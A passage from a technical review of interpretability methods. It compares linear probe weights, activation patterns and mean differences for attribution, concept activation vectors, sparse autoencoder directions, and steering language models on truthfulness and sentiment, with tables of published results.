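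They suggest that alignment may even be desirable for PatternNet, which is meant to recover the signal's direction. This would be true only if the signal were also the strongest variation in the data. In the two-layer heartbeat network, PatternNet returns (1, 0.9), close to the direction of greatest variance, (1, 0.95), and almost all of that variance comes from the heartbeat.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) explains why such maps can look convincing even when the weights are random. It studies Guided Backpropagation, LRP and two related methods. When many neurons have random weight vectors, the ReLU switches off the neurons whose vectors point away from the input, and the altered rules discard negative values that would otherwise cancel part of the sum. The remaining vectors add up to roughly the input.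 Zheng and colleagues prove this for a random network with one large hidden layer. They conclude that the maps show input information that the network uses, not how much each pixel matters. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, lists failing such checks as the typical problem with methods that modify the backward pass.

PatternNet and PatternAttribution therefore matter mainly as part of the history of the idea. They showed that the weights of individual neurons are poor indicators of the signal, but a sharp heat map from either method is weak evidence about why a network predicted one class rather than another.

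### PatternLocal: a pattern for one input

Another approach avoids the network's layers altogether. Gjølbye and colleagues fit a linear model to the network's behaviour around one example and convert the weights of that model. Their method, PatternLocal, has four steps:

1. Simplify the example if it has many inputs, for instance by grouping pixels into patches called superpixels.
2. Use LIME or a similar method to fit a linear surrogate to the model's outputs near the example. This gives local weights w.
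3. Apply the surrogate to the training data, simplified in the same way, and give more weight to examples that are close to the one being explained.
4. Regress the inputs on the surrogate's outputs.

With an L2 penalty of strength λ, the result is

a = Cov_local[x, wᵀx] / (Var_local[wᵀx] + λ)

where "local" means that nearby examples count more. By using real data, the third step brings back the correlations between inputs that LIME usually ignores. Gjølbye and colleagues regress on the surrogate's output and not on the true label because the label would explain the task, whatever the model had learned.

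In the three-input example, the local weights at s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −1 were (−1, 1, 2). Multiplying them by the covariance matrix of the whole dataset gives (−1, 1, 0), so the suppressor's value is zero, as it is at every other point.

Gjølbye and colleagues present this as a proof for neighbourhoods of any size, but they use the covariance of the whole dataset, which is correct only when the neighbourhood is very wide. Suppose each training example counts in proportion to exp(−distance² / 2τ²), where τ is the width of the neighbourhood. The suppressor's entry is then 2 / (1 + τ²) times the size of the other two.

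| Width τ | Local pattern, scaled so that x₂ has 1 |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | (−1, 1, 2) |
| 1 | (−1, 1, 1) |
| 3 | (−1, 1, 0.2) |
| Unlimited | (−1, 1, 0) |

In a narrow neighbourhood, the inputs hardly vary together, so there is little correlation to correct for and the pattern reverts to the weights. A wide neighbourhood removes the suppressor from the pattern, but is reliable only if the inputs are correlated in much the same way throughout the data. If the correlations differ between regions, there may be no width that works well.

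### How PatternLocal performed

Gjølbye and colleagues first used the benchmark of T-shaped and L-shaped figures, with 40,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels in each dataset. In one nonlinear problem, the class depended on whether the two figures had the same sign, and in the other, on which figure appeared at a random position and rotation. PatternLocal outperformed the other attribution methods in both, though simple edge detectors did as well or better with moving figures on a correlated background. As they increased the share of correlated background noise, the other methods got worse while PatternLocal remained stable, as we would expect from a method that corrects for suppressors.

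To get these results, the researchers tried 200 combinations of settings for each dataset and model, including neighbourhood widths from 0.5 to 30, and kept the one whose maps best matched the known location of the figures. This is a large advantage that users won't have, because nobody knows the correct map for real data, and the example above shows how much the choice of width can matter. The researchers tuned competing methods in the same way, but several had no settings to tune.

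They then tested several methods on the brain scans with artificial lesions. The table gives two errors for these methods, measured over the whole image and over only the regions with importance scores above 0.9 out of 1. "Distance" is how far the importance would have to move to match the lesions, as a fraction of the largest distance in the image. "Misplaced" is the share of importance outside the lesions.

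| Method | Distance, whole image | Distance, top regions | Misplaced, whole image | Misplaced, top regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.102 | 0.158 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Laplace edge filter | 0.131 | 0.185 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Over the whole image, PatternLocal was barely better than LIME and worse than the edge filter. In the top regions it had the smallest distance error, but 83% of the importance lay outside the lesions. The gradient methods placed less importance outside the lesions there on average, but their results varied enormously from image to image. Gjølbye and colleagues consider the top regions more realistic, since people mostly look at those, and they attribute part of the error to the coarse superpixels. Their claim that PatternLocal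 consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks is still too strong. The improvement over LIME in the top regions is the clearest evidence that the conversion helps on these scans.

PatternLocal also needs enough representative training data near the example, and it assumes that each input represents the same thing in every example. The assumption is reasonable for aligned brain scans, where a given pixel shows about the same part of the brain in each scan. In ordinary photographs, the same pixel may be a dog's ear in one picture and sky in the next, so the covariance between pixels carries little information about any particular dog.

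### Removing the correlations before training

If correlations between inputs cause suppression, we could try to remove those correlations before training. Whitening is a linear transformation that makes the inputs uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1. For a linear model on whitened inputs, the weights and the pattern point in the same direction. But the pattern describes the whitened inputs, which are mixtures of the original ones.

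Sphering, a common form of whitening, multiplies the inputs by Σ^(−1/2), the inverse of the square root of the covariance matrix. In the heartbeat example, this gives

z₁ = 0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂ = 0.8s + 0.20d
z₂ = −0.6x₁ + 0.87x₂ = −0.6s + 0.27d

The best weights are now (0.8, −0.6). They correctly show that both new inputs contain the signal, because the transformation moved some of s into z₂. If we drew these weights on a map of the original sensors, we would again mark the sensor that records only the heartbeat.

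Clark and colleagues worked through five such transformations for a two-input problem with a suppressor. Only partial regression, which replaces each input with the part that the others can't predict, gave the suppressor's replacement a weight of zero. In the heartbeat example, x₁ becomes x₁ − x₂ = s, which needs no further correction. But x₂ becomes x₂ − 0.9x₁, whose correlation with s is −0.95, so its zero weight doesn't mean that it lacks the signal. Clark and colleagues add that with more than two inputs, the weight of the suppressor's replacement won't generally be zero.

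They then trained a linear model and two kinds of neural network on small versions of the T and L images, with and without whitening, and applied 16 attribution methods. Averaged over all methods and problems, correlated backgrounds made the maps less accurate. Sphering and two closely related transformations brought accuracy nearly back to the level for uncorrelated backgrounds. Partial regression helped less, although it was the only transformation that worked in the two-input analysis. Cholesky whitening, which processes the pixels in a fixed order and leaves the top-left one unchanged, also helped less. The benefit varied considerably between attribution methods.

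The benchmark may overstate how well sphering works, because Clark and colleagues made the correlated backgrounds by smoothing independent noise, and sphering comes close to reversing that kind of smoothing. They conclude that whitening offers no fundamental protection against suppressors. It would help in general only if the data contained no more independent sources of signal and noise than inputs. With more sources, whitening has to mix informative and uninformative parts, which could make the maps worse. Removing correlations also leaves any nonlinear dependence between inputs untouched. And because whitening changes the data a model learns from, it can't be used to explain a model already trained on the original inputs.

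## Probe weights and concept directions inside neural networks

Researchers also fit linear models to the hidden states of neural networks to estimate whether a concept is present, such as a timestamp in the corner of a photograph. A hidden state h is the vector a network computes at a given layer, with one number per neuron. An image network computes hidden states from a picture, and a language model computes one at each layer for every token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Neuron values vary together, much as electrode signals do, so the linear model's weights can be misleading in the same way.

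### Probes and concept activation vectors

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to read a concept from a layer's hidden states. If it predicts the concept on new examples, the layer contains information about the concept. The probe's weight vector w is a filter over the layer's neurons.

In 2018 Been Kim and colleagues gave such vectors a second use. They introduced the concept activation vector (CAV), a direction that points from the hidden states of examples without a concept to those of examples with it. They took this direction from the weights of a linear classifier. Their method, testing with CAVs (TCAV), measures whether a network's output depends on the concept. It computes the gradient g of the output with respect to the hidden state, and then

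sensitivity = gᵀ · CAV

Sensitivity is the rate at which the output rises as the hidden state moves along the concept activation vector (CAV). The TCAV score is the share of examples with positive sensitivity. A score near 0.5 suggests that the concept has no consistent influence.

The calculation makes sense only if hidden states really move along the CAV when the concept appears, and nothing guarantees this for a filter. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, therefore proposed to predict each neuron from the concept label t instead of predicting the label from the neurons:

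a = Cov[h, t] / Var[t]

This is the label's activation pattern, and for a label with two values it equals the mean difference Δμ. It has one entry per neuron but, despite the similar name, is not a hidden state or "activation".

Rescaling a neuron changes its weight and its pattern entry in opposite directions, just as measuring age in decades instead of years would. Only the pattern still describes how the hidden states move. Pahde and colleagues point out that people who train concept activation vectors (CAVs) commonly don't put neurons on a common scale.

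### Comparing both directions with a known concept

To compare the two directions with the truth, Pahde and colleagues needed concepts that they could add to an image or take away. They used three datasets:

- Photographs of skin lesions, with a timestamp inserted into 1% of the melanoma images.
- X-rays of children's hands, with the brightness raised in 20% of the images from one age group.
- FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds in which a single part, such as the beak or the wings, defines each of ten classes and the other parts are random.

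Researchers computed each image's hidden state with and without the concept, and treated the change as the true concept direction. They then measured how similar this direction was, by cosine similarity, to a pattern and to the weights of a support vector machine (SVM) at all 13 convolutional layers of the image network VGG-16. The pattern was closer to the true direction at every layer on all three datasets. The SVM weights were better at separating images with the concept from those without it. Putting the neurons on a common scale brought the weights closer to the true direction, but the patterns were still closer.

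This comparison favours the pattern by design, because a mean difference estimates almost exactly the average change in hidden state. It is still the right comparison for TCAV, which depends on how hidden states move. The size of the gap was also unknown beforehand, and a filter could have been close enough for practical use.

### Sensitivity scores that depend on the noise

A toy example shows how a filter can make TCAV fail. Suppose the hidden state has two neurons, the network's output is h₁ − h₂, and the concept adds 1 to both neurons. The concept then has no effect on the output, so the sensitivity should be zero.

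Suppose the noise in the two neurons is uncorrelated, with variance 1.25 in the first and 0.25 in the second. A linear discriminant trained to detect the concept gives the quieter neuron more weight, so its filter is proportional to (0.2, 1). The gradient of the network's output is (1, −1), so the sensitivity along this filter is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Swapping the two noise levels changes the filter to (1, 0.2) and the sensitivity to +0.8, even though the network and the concept stay the same. The pattern is (1, 1) in both cases, and the sensitivity along it is zero.

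Pahde and colleagues rotated the noise direction through 180 degrees in a version of this experiment. The filter's sensitivity changed with the angle, while the pattern's stayed at zero. In a linear network, the gradient is the same for every example, so all sensitivities have the same sign and the TCAV score is 0 or 1, which makes its error as large as possible. A tiny estimation error in the pattern would have the same effect, because the score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities. It is therefore safer to look at the sensitivities themselves.

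The FunnyBirds images allow a test on real networks, because a network trained on them has to use the part that defines each class. The TCAV score for that part should therefore be far from 0.5. On VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0, patterns gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible, while filters gave scores closer to 0.5. On ResNet-18, both kinds of CAV gave perfect scores. In one example, a filter for "wings" produced so much noise across the image that the total sensitivity was negative, which would mean that wings count against the class they define.

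### Training a network to ignore a timestamp

A CAV can also help correct a network that has learned to use an artefact as a shortcut. Pahde and colleagues continued training their networks with an extra penalty, (gᵀ · CAV)², where g is the gradient of the output with respect to the layer's activations. This discourages the output from changing along the artefact's CAV. If the CAV points the wrong way, the penalty applies to the wrong direction and the network can keep using the shortcut.

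The researchers measured how much of each network's prediction a heat map attributed to the region containing the inserted timestamp. The filters in the table come from four kinds of linear classifier.

| Network | Before correction | With filters | With the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.62 | 0.54 to 0.60 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

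The large improvement occurred only in VGG-16, where it also appeared for a real artefact, the band-aids visible in some of the photographs. For the band-aids, the share fell from 0.51 to 0.31 with the pattern and to between 0.43 and 0.50 with filters.

Heat maps are a questionable measure of reliance, since Clark and colleagues found that they highlight a watermark whether or not a network has learned to use it. Accuracy is more informative. When every test image had a timestamp, ResNet-18 was right 54% of the time before correction, 54% to 60% with filters and 73% with the pattern. So the pattern helped this network too, though the heat maps barely changed. But the pattern also lowered accuracy on images without timestamps from 84% to 76%, while the filters lowered it by at most two points. Pushing the output to be constant along the pattern evidently removed some information that ResNet-18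 needed for the diagnosis. On brightened X-rays, ResNet-18 was more accurate with three of the four filters than with the pattern, and equally accurate with the fourth.

### 150 probes in two language models

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) provide the best measurement of the gap in language models, in an appendix to *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They studied LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 reasoning tasks. They first let a model write out its reasoning step by step. Then they copied single hidden states from that run into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately, and labelled each state by whether the second run now gave the correct answer.

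They trained 150 logistic regression probes with an L2 penalty to predict this label, covering every task at three layers of each model. The probes worked fairly well. At the layers used for the main results, the average probability that a probe ranked a helpful state above an unhelpful one was 0.84 for LLaMA and 0.80 for Qwen. For each probe, they compared the weights, the pattern Σw and the mean difference. They also trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and recorded the least similar pair among the five versions.

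| Median cosine similarity | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and pattern | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Pattern and mean difference | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Least similar versions of the weights | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Least similar versions of the pattern | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Least similar versions of the mean difference | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A cosine of 0.30 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees, and 0.23 to about 77 degrees. The weights were closer to perpendicular than parallel to the mean difference.

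Correlated neurons explain only part of this gap. Mehrafarin and Konstas standardised the neurons for training and then converted the weights back to the original units, which divides each weight by its neuron's standard deviation. Pattern entries grow with the standard deviation, so neurons with very different variances would produce a low cosine even if they were uncorrelated. For least squares, the pattern and the mean difference agree exactly, so the 0.99 mainly confirms that these logistic probes behave much like least squares.

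The stability figures overstate how stable all three vectors are, because any two versions of a probe share three quarters of their training questions. Tian and Zalesky found that this kind of overlap made brain maps look far more reliable than they were. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) uses a stricter test, splitting the topics of the examples into two halves and comparing the directions from each. The table shows the agreement between halves for one model, using the hidden state of the last token.

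| Language | Mean difference | Probe weights |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Hausa | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| Yoruba | 0.11 | −0.02 |

The mean difference was more repeatable than the probe direction in English and Hausa. In Yoruba neither direction was reliable, and the gap between them could be due to chance. The comparison used layers not chosen for probe stability, so the gap might be smaller at other layers.

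### From the best detector to the mean difference and beyond

Filters and mean differences are two points on a continuous scale, as Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, explain in an appendix. Take any direction u of length 1 and project the hidden states onto it. Let R² be the squared correlation of the projection with the concept label, and V the variance of the projection. If the concept is present in half of the examples and we code the label as 1 and −1, then

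R² · V = (uᵀΔμ)² / 4

The right side is largest when u points along Δμ. A least-squares probe finds the direction with the highest R², regardless of how much the hidden states vary along it. The mean difference maximises R² times V, so it tends toward directions that predict the concept well and along which the states also vary a lot.

Continuum regression, which Stone and Brooks introduced in 1990, makes the importance of variance adjustable. It maximises

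R² · V^γ

This gives the least-squares filter at γ = 0 and the mean difference at γ = 1. As γ grows without limit, the result depends less and less on the label and approaches the first principal component, the direction in which the data vary most. The table applies this to the Gaussian example, in which only x₁ carries the signal.

| γ | Direction | R² | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | 0.84 | 0.53 |
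| 0.5 | (1, 0.09) | 0.70 | 3.19 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.69 | 3.27 |
| Unlimited | (1, −0.10) | 0.68 | 3.30 |

The direction rotates away from the filter mostly before γ reaches 0.5. After that it hardly changes, because the signal in this example lies close to the direction of greatest variance. But in a hidden state with thousands of neurons, the first principal component may be unrelated to the concept.

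Fel and colleagues tested the whole range of direction estimates on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds shown against land or water. They used training images in which the background perfectly predicts the type of bird. For each estimate of the background direction, they trained classifiers on the hidden states of a fixed image network and used the estimate to penalise them for relying on the background. They then measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the classifiers handled worst.

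Accuracy was lowest at the least-squares end of the scale, at about 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a nonlinear one. It rose quickly with γ, levelled off between γ = 1 and γ = 2, and then declined. The nonlinear classifier was about 1.5 percentage points more accurate near γ = 1.5 than with the mean difference.

Fel and colleagues attribute the result to how the background affects the hidden state. A change of δ in the background moves the hidden state by δ times the pattern, so a linear classifier ignores the background only if its weights are perpendicular to the pattern. A penalty that makes them perpendicular to the filter doesn't achieve this. Part of the poor result at γ = 0 may have a simpler cause, though. The penalty multiplies the gradient along a direction by the hidden state's component along it, so at a given strength it has less effect in directions where the states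 barely vary. The plateau also means that the results don't single out the mean difference as the best direction. Fel and colleagues use it because it is the only direction on the plateau with a simple formula.

### Encoder and decoder directions in sparse autoencoders

A probe needs labelled examples of a concept that someone has thought of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for concepts without labels. It is a small network that reconstructs hidden states from a long list of units called latents, with a penalty that keeps most of the latents at zero for any given input. Ideally, each latent corresponds to one concept. An SAE computes

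z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)
ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each row of the encoder matrix W_enc is a filter that determines how active a latent is. The matching column of the decoder matrix W_dec is what that latent adds to the reconstruction. With the latents fixed, finding the decoder that best reconstructs the hidden state h means regressing h on all the latents at once. The same regression defines the patterns when there are several factors, so Fel and colleagues call the decoder's side the pattern.

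If the decoder columns were all perpendicular to each other, the encoder rows could copy them. When two columns aren't perpendicular, a row that detects the first concept and ignores the second must be perpendicular to the second column, so it can't point in the same direction as its own column. If the two columns have a cosine similarity of 0.6, for example, the row's similarity with its own column is at most 0.8. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), the average similarity between matching rows and columns was 0.57, and it was lower for features that resembled other features.

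Rows and columns can also separate when the concepts themselves are perpendicular. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, describe how this happens when one concept implies another. The word "short" always starts with S. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and q a perpendicular direction for "short", both of length 1. The hidden state is then p for other words with S and p + q for "short". Two SAEs reconstruct both states perfectly:

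| | Encoder rows | Decoder columns | Active latents for "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One concept per latent | p and q | p and q | 2 |
| Absorption | p − q and q | p and q + p | 1 |

In the second SAE, the "starts with S" latent is off for "short", because (p − q)ᵀ(p + q) = 0, and the "short" latent supplies both directions. This solution has a lower sparsity penalty. If 5% of the inputs are "short" and another 20% are other words that start with S, the average total activity of the two latents falls from 0.30 to 0.25. Chanin and colleagues prove that every intermediate degree of absorption also reconstructs the states perfectly, and that the penalty falls steadily as absorption increases.

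The encoder row p − q has the same form as the filter that subtracts the heartbeat. Someone who read it as a description of the concept would conclude that being the word "short" is evidence against starting with S. Fel and colleagues summarise absorption as the encoder turning away from related features while the decoder stays the same, and they recommend using decoder columns to specify a concept. Their summary is right for the "starts with S" latent but not for the "short" latent. The "short" latent's encoder row is still q, but its decoder column now includes p, so a decoder column isn't always a clean concept direction either.

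Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect by training a small SAE on artificial data, then looked for it in SAEs trained on real language models. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 appeared to detect words that start with S. It stayed off for "short", and latent 1085, which detects variants of that word, was active instead. Latent 1085's similarity to a "starts with S" probe was only 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but latent 1085 was about five times as active. Removing its component along the probe direction eliminated most of its effect on the model's spelling of the word. They found absorption in all of the hundreds of SAEs they tested. They suggest that a mismatch between rows and columns could help detect it, but overlapping features also cause mismatches.

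The sparsity penalty can also have the opposite result, with one latent for a whole family of concepts. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, derive when this is cheaper. Suppose k related concepts are active together, such as several kinds of fruit, and each differs from the family's common direction by an amount α. With a cost of λ per active latent, separate latents cost λk. A single shared latent costs λ plus a reconstruction error of α²k, so it is cheaper when

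λ > α²k / (k − 1)

For α = 0.5 the threshold is 0.5 with two concepts and about 0.31 with five.

### When to use the filter

The filter is the right tool for detecting whether a concept is present in a particular hidden state. In the Gaussian example, a classifier that used the mean difference as its weights would make about seven times as many errors. Pahde and colleagues recommend filters for this purpose, and they also found that filters separated the classes better.

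A post-hoc concept bottleneck model, for example, replaces a hidden state with a list of concept scores. Because the final classifier uses only these scores, each score has to reflect whether its concept is present, but its weight vector doesn't have to point in the direction hidden states would move if the concept changed. For the same reason, the encoder rows of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are better detectors, while its decoder columns better describe what a latent adds.

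The mean difference can still be a usable detector. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examines how language models handle conflicting instructions, and compares the mean difference, logistic regression and the filter Σ⁻¹Δμ as probes. All three separated the outcomes, but only the mean difference's output was still correlated with the strongest remaining variation in the hidden states, which is noise for a detector.

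### When the mean difference misleads

The mean difference shows how hidden states move with a concept only if the examples with and without the concept are otherwise alike. Suppose the concept moves the hidden state by v and a second factor, such as the topic of the text, moves it by u. If the second factor is present in a share p₁ of the examples with the concept and p₀ of those without it, then

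Δμ = v + (p₁ − p₀)u

With shares of 90% and 10%, the mean difference is v + 0.8u. More examples of the same kind wouldn't correct the error, because it comes from the choice of examples.

In this situation the filter can be closer to v than the mean difference is. Let v be (1, 0) and u be (0, 1), with independent noise of variance 0.04 in each neuron. The mean difference is (1, 0.8), and its cosine similarity with v is 0.78. The topic still varies within each class, which raises the variance of the second neuron to 0.13, so the filter gives that neuron less weight. The filter is proportional to (1, 0.25), and its similarity with v is 0.97. As with fertiliser and weeds in the wheat field, a coefficient can partly separate two factors that a covariance combines. This works here because the two factors affect different neurons. If v and u overlapped, the filter would tilt away from u and no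 longer match v.

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) computed directions for ten concepts from a deliberately skewed set of language-model examples, about 90% of which came from a single topic. The difference between a concept's mean and the average of all the class means then mostly represented that topic. It had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic's direction and was much less effective for steering.

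A confounder can be harder to notice when it is part of the task. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) considers models that judge whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. On pairs that contradict each other, a model succeeds by answering "contradiction" and usually fails by answering "entailment". The mean difference between successes and failures is therefore close to the difference between the two answers, and may contain little about the logic of the sentences. One remedy is to balance entailing and contradicting pairs within both the successes and the failures, so that the difference between the answers cancels out.

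Concepts can also occur together. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, beards, moustaches and neckties often appear in the same pictures, so their mean differences point in similar directions. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty that pushes the directions for different concepts to be perpendicular. The resulting directions were almost perpendicular and separated the concepts about as well as before. But good separation doesn't show that a direction is correct, as the filters demonstrate. If a network really uses some of the same neurons for beards and moustaches, forcing their directions apart would remove part of the true movement.

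Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give simpler advice for artefacts that are more common in one class, which is usually to take all the examples from a single class. For the timestamps in the skin photographs, this means comparing melanomas with and without a timestamp. Comparing the timestamped melanomas with all the other images would mix the direction of the timestamp with that of the disease. Even within one class, the two groups may still differ in other ways, such as the camera or the hospital, and a researcher can balance only recorded differences.

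## Which direction to use for steering or erasing a concept

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its hidden states while it runs. Erasure removes a concept from the hidden states so that later computations can't use it. Both change the hidden states, so they depend on how the concept appears there. A probe's weights only give a way to read the concept, but researchers have often used them for both purposes because a probe's success at detecting honesty, for example, seems to show where honesty is represented.

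### What a filter adds to a hidden state

In the Gaussian example, the mean difference was (3, 0) and the filter was (1, 2). Suppose the two inputs are neurons, and we want a state without the concept to get the same probe output as a state with it. The output has to rise by 3, the difference between the two classes' average outputs. Adding 0.6 times the filter, or (0.6, 1.2), does this, but it moves the first neuron by only a fifth of the distance between the classes and moves the second neuron, which has nothing to do with the concept, by about three standard deviations. The model would hardly ever produce such a state by itself. Adding the mean difference also raises the output by 3, and it moves the average state of one class exactly onto the average state of the other.

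This makes the mean difference the natural candidate for steering but doesn't guarantee a change in behaviour. For a small push δ, the model's output changes by about gᵀδ, where g is the gradient of the output with respect to the hidden state. The gradient depends on what the later layers use from the hidden state, and the table shows three possibilities.

| Later layers read | g | Effect of adding (3, 0) | Effect of adding (0.6, 1.2) |
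|---|---|---|---|
| The first neuron | (1, 0) | 3 | 0.6 |
| The same combination as the probe | (1, 2) | 3 | 3 |
| The second neuron | (0, 1) | 0 | 1.2 |

If the later layers use the same combination as the probe, the filter has the same steering effect as the mean difference with less than half the length. If they use only the second neuron, the mean difference has no effect, and the filter changes the output for reasons unrelated to the concept. We can't tell which case applies from the hidden states alone, so we need experiments on the model.

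### Early comparisons

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make the language model LLaMA-7B more truthful. For each of its attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, they trained a probe to distinguish true answers from false ones. While the model wrote its answers, they added a vector to the outputs of the heads with the most accurate probes. They scored the answers by multiplying the share that was truthful by the share that was informative, so a model couldn't do well by always declining to comment.

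The score was 30.5% without steering, 31.2% with random directions, 34.8% with the probe weights and 42.3% with the mean difference. The researchers tuned the steering strength separately for each direction. The mean difference also shifted the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary text more, with a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of 0.27, compared with 0.06 for the probe weights. Part of its advantage may therefore have come from stronger steering.

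Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, computed directions from true and false statements about cities and numbers, then tested them on statements about Spanish vocabulary. They measured how far steering with each direction made Llama 2 treat false statements as true, or true statements as false. An effect of 1 on false statements means the model labelled them "true" as confidently as it labelled true ones. With directions from the city statements, the effect on false statements was 0.13 for logistic regression and 0.77 for the mean difference in the 13B model, and 0.55 and 0.58 in the 70B model. Across all the true/false training sets, both models, and both changes (false to true and true to false), the mean difference did better than logistic regression in 14 of 16 comparisons.

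They explained the result by the same tilt as in the Gaussian example, with logistic regression avoiding other features that overlap with the truth direction. But their scaling also favoured the mean difference. They scaled each vector so that, by the probe's own measure, adding it turned the average false statement into the average true one. In the Gaussian example, this scaling gave (0.6, 1.2), which has a length of 1.3 instead of 3. A filter scaled this way is never longer than the mean difference, so they pushed less along the logistic regression directions.

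A strong effect also doesn't prove that a direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark computed another mean difference, this time from nonfactual text whose last token was either likely or unlikely. This direction was a poor detector of truth, but it had an effect of 0.70 on false statements in the 13B model. They suggest it had this effect because true statements in the Spanish test set were usually also the more probable ones.

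*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) also found that the mean difference influenced the output most, this time by reflecting hidden states across the plane perpendicular to each direction. The effects were fairly small in the middle layers.

*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to prefer the mean difference. If the texts in each pair differ only in the concept, and the two hidden states in every pair differ by the same vector v, then the average of the differences is exactly v, while a classifier's weights may only approximate its direction. This is a strong assumption, and the confounders in the previous section show what can happen when the examples differ in other ways too.

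*AxBench* (2025), a steering benchmark, extended the comparison to sparse autoencoders and found that they steered worse than simple baselines, including the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker summarise its results as showing that a probe and the mean difference can detect a concept equally well but steer differently. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut the benchmark's conclusion about sparse autoencoders. When they used labelled data to select and name the latents, steering with them came close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. So at least part of the earlier failure came from choosing the wrong latents.

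### A family of directions between the probe and the mean difference

These comparisons looked at separate directions, often at strengths that disturbed the model by different amounts. In November 2026, Sadeghi and Becker tested a whole family of directions at a fixed side effect. The family is

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where Σ_W is the covariance matrix within a class. With enough data, λ = 0 gives the linear discriminant. As λ grows, the correlations between neurons matter less and the direction approaches the mean difference. In the Gaussian example, this is the path from (1, 2) to (1, 0) that the ridge penalty produced.

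The unit for λ is τ, the average variance of a neuron within a class. In the Gaussian example, τ is 0.585, and the direction at λ = τ is (1, 0.41). The real hidden states had thousands of neurons, more than the number of examples, so the estimated Σ_W had no inverse. Some regularisation was therefore necessary even for a good probe.

Sadeghi and Becker ran the experiment on LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B with two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. To steer, they added a multiple of w_λ to the hidden state at one layer slightly before the middle of the model. They compared directions at strengths that gave the same KL divergence on 200 neutral sentences. For truthfulness, they measured how much steering increased the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, they measured the change in the odds of positive words over negative ones at the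 end of a restaurant-style review prompt.

Probes worked best near λ = τ in all six combinations of model and concept. There, a random example with the concept scored higher than one without it 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for the mean difference. Steering worked best between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference. The table shows steering effects relative to that of the mean difference, so 1 means equally strong. The "best λ" columns use the λ that did best on one half of the test data and show its effect on the other half.

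| Concept and model | λ = τ | λ = τ, matched texts | Best λ | Best λ, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

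For truthfulness, no direction was clearly better than the mean difference, and the direction at λ = τ steered only 21% to 64% as strongly. For sentiment, the best intermediate directions steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference. But the researchers had computed the sentiment directions from the first 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and an unfinished closing sentence. When they used the same texts for both, the gain disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank in Qwen.

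Gemma's truthfulness results changed in the opposite way. For the matched texts, Sadeghi and Becker removed an instruction from the prompt, which cut the effect of the mean difference to about a third. The value of 1.87 mainly reflects this drop. Still, the direction at λ = τ steered better than the mean difference here, so the mean difference isn't always the safer choice.

Most of the results fit a simple model in which only the component of a push along the mean difference, Δμ, matters. The effect of a push is then its length times its cosine similarity with Δμ. Near the probe end, this cosine was 0.25 to 0.46, and the side-effect limit allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as for Δμ. The model therefore predicts that probes steer between a third and two thirds as strongly as Δμ. Across the family, its predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 to 1.00. For sentiment,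 it underestimated the effects of the intermediate directions, which suggests that some directions perpendicular to Δμ also influence the output.

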